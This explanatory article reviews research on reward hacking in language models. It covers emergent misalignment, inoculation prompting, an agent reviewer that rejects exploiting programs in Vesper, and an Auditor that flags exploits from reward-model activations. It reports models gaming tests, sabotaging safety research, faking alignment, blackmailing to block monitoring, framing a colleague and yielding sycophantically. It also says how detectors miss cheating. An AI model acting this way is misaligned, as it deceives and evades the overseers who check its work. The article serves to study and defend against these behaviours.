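### When the habit spreads

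Anthropic reported in November 2025 that reward hacking can affect a language model's behavior on other tasks, whereas an agent that learns a loop in Montezuma's Revenge can use it only in that game. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the study's main result was that models which learned to exploit coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their developers' aims. Researchers call this spread from a narrow habit to wider misconduct *emergent misalignment*.

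The most reliable remedy was *inoculation prompting*, in which the developer tells the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable in this setting. The model still learns to hack, but because it has been told that hacking is acceptable, it doesn't generalise from hacking to other misconduct.

Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model. They used 103 coding problems and deliberately made the tests wrong, so that a correct program would fail. They also gave the model hints about two exploits. In runs where the model learned to hack, it did so nearly every time by the end.

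The researchers then tested the model in other situations. In one, it could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system from being introduced. In another, it could frame a human colleague for a regulatory violation to gain influence. Misalignment rose as the model learned to hack, but not in runs where it never learned to. Models trained with an inoculation prompt also hacked, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that never hacked.

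A developer can't always control later training, so Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. But after it learned to hack, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs of the ordinary model. The documents changed how the model described reward hacking but didn't prevent hacking from leading to broader misalignment. This is another reason to be careful with a model's account of its behaviour.

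The evidence for inoculation prompting is good but not unanimous. Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit in the models it tested. In separate experiments, Anthropic found that longer training sometimes weakened the effect. The prompt also doesn't stop the reward hacking. Jose and Stastny got low misalignment scores without the prompt by repairing the tests, which also removed the opportunity to hack.

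### A second agent as reviewer

A detector for the middle-room bug has to recognise one jump in one room, but programs written by a language model can contain many kinds of exploit, so a detector for them has to judge the code more generally. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) used another agent to do this.

Vesper is a system that searches for better algorithms. It picks an earlier program, usually one with a high score, and asks a coding agent to improve it. An evaluator scores the new version, then a separate agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Vesper doesn't use rejected programs as later starting points. Without this step, one program with an inflated score could dominate the search, much as a looping copy could take over Go-With-Uncertainty.

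Ishibashi and colleagues tested Vesper on a geometry problem. The program has to fit 26 non-overlapping circles into a square with sides of length 1 and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. When they switched off the reviewer, GPT-5.2-codex produced programs with scores above 10 billion.

Such a score is plainly impossible. The circles' total area can't exceed 1, so

π(r₁² + r₂² + … + r₂₆²) ≤ 1

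For a given total area, the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are equal, so the sum can't exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. Ishibashi and colleagues therefore discarded every score above 3 when they compared the results. This filter can't catch an exploit that produces a false score below the cutoff, such as 2.7.

The reviewer rejected about 8 per cent of GPT-5.2-codex's programs, and 16.6 per cent when the agents could consult a database of earlier attempts. It rejected none from the weaker GPT-5.1-codex-mini. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models need more checking. This is plausible and agrees with what Pan and colleagues found in simulated tasks, but the test covered only two models, one problem and two runs per setting.

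The reviewer's benefit to the search is less clear. Without the database, GPT-5.2-codex's best valid score was 2.63599 with or without the reviewer. GPT-5.1-codex-mini did slightly worse with the reviewer, probably because the reviews used up part of a fixed budget. The reviewer was GPT-5.1-codex-mini, so a weaker model was judging GPT-5.2-codex's work, and Ishibashi and colleagues give no error rate for its decisions.

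A detector can easily miss cases of cheating. METR searched one set of runs in two ways, by inspecting unusually high scores and by asking a language model to look for cheating. Both methods found the same two cases, but the language model found two that the score inspection missed, and the score inspection found one that the language model missed.

### Looking inside the reward model

A reward model's internal activity may contain more information than the score it produces. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), Beigi, Jin and colleagues used that activity to detect exploits.

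Two networks train against a fixed reward model. The *Hacker* is a language model that earns reward for answers the reward model rates highly and the *Auditor* fails to flag. The Auditor takes the numbers from the reward model's last layer before the rating and estimates the probability A that an answer is genuine. It keeps learning from the Hacker's new exploits.

The Auditor needs examples of exploits, but some of the Hacker's highly rated answers are simply good. Beigi and colleagues choose examples with the score

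S = (1 − C) × G

Each question comes with one answer that people preferred and one that they rejected. G is the amount by which the Hacker's rating exceeds the preferred answer's, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' ratings. C measures how closely the direction from the rejected answer to the Hacker's answer, inside the reward model, matches the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one. Suppose the ratings are 0.4 for the rejected answer, 0.8 for the preferred one and 1.0 for the Hacker's. Then G is 0.5. S is 0.4 if C is 0.2, but only 0.05 if C is 0.9, because the answer then seems to have earned its rating in the way people wanted.

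The trained Auditor then adjusts the reward in ordinary training:

adjusted reward = rating × A^γ

Here γ sets the strictness and isn't a discount factor. With γ set to 2, two answers both rated 0.9 would keep rewards of about 0.71 and 0.04 if A is 0.89 for the first and 0.21 for the second. The formula needs positive ratings, since multiplying a negative one by a small number would raise it.

Those values of A are averages from a test on 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits. The reward model rated the two groups almost equally, at 0.91 and 0.89. GPT-4, which read only the text, gave average scores of 0.78 and 0.34, so the internal values separated the groups better than GPT-4's scores did.

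Ordinary training led Llama-3.1-8B to cheat on 56.9 per cent of coding tasks, and the Auditor reduced this to 18.4 per cent. The share of problems the model solved on separate tests rose slightly, from 37.1 to 38.4 per cent. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers reduced cheating only to 32.3 per cent. Even with the Auditor, the model still cheated far more often than it had before reinforcement learning, when the rate was 3.8 per cent.

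In the tests, exploits also spread from one kind of task to another. A Hacker trained only to game coding tests became more sycophantic, giving up correct answers when a user disagreed 58.7 per cent of the time, up from 36.2 per cent. Detection transferred less evenly. An Auditor trained on sycophancy was fairly good at recognising answers padded to gain a higher rating, but not much better than chance at recognising coding exploits.

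The method requires access to the reward model's internal numbers, and the reward model can't change during training. The Auditor is also fixed once it starts to adjust rewards, but Beigi and colleagues argue that it can still work because it has already faced a Hacker trained to evade it. As with detectors in games, penalizing detected cheating can encourage evasion, so METR instead suggests using the detector to find the fault in the scoring program, then fixing that fault.
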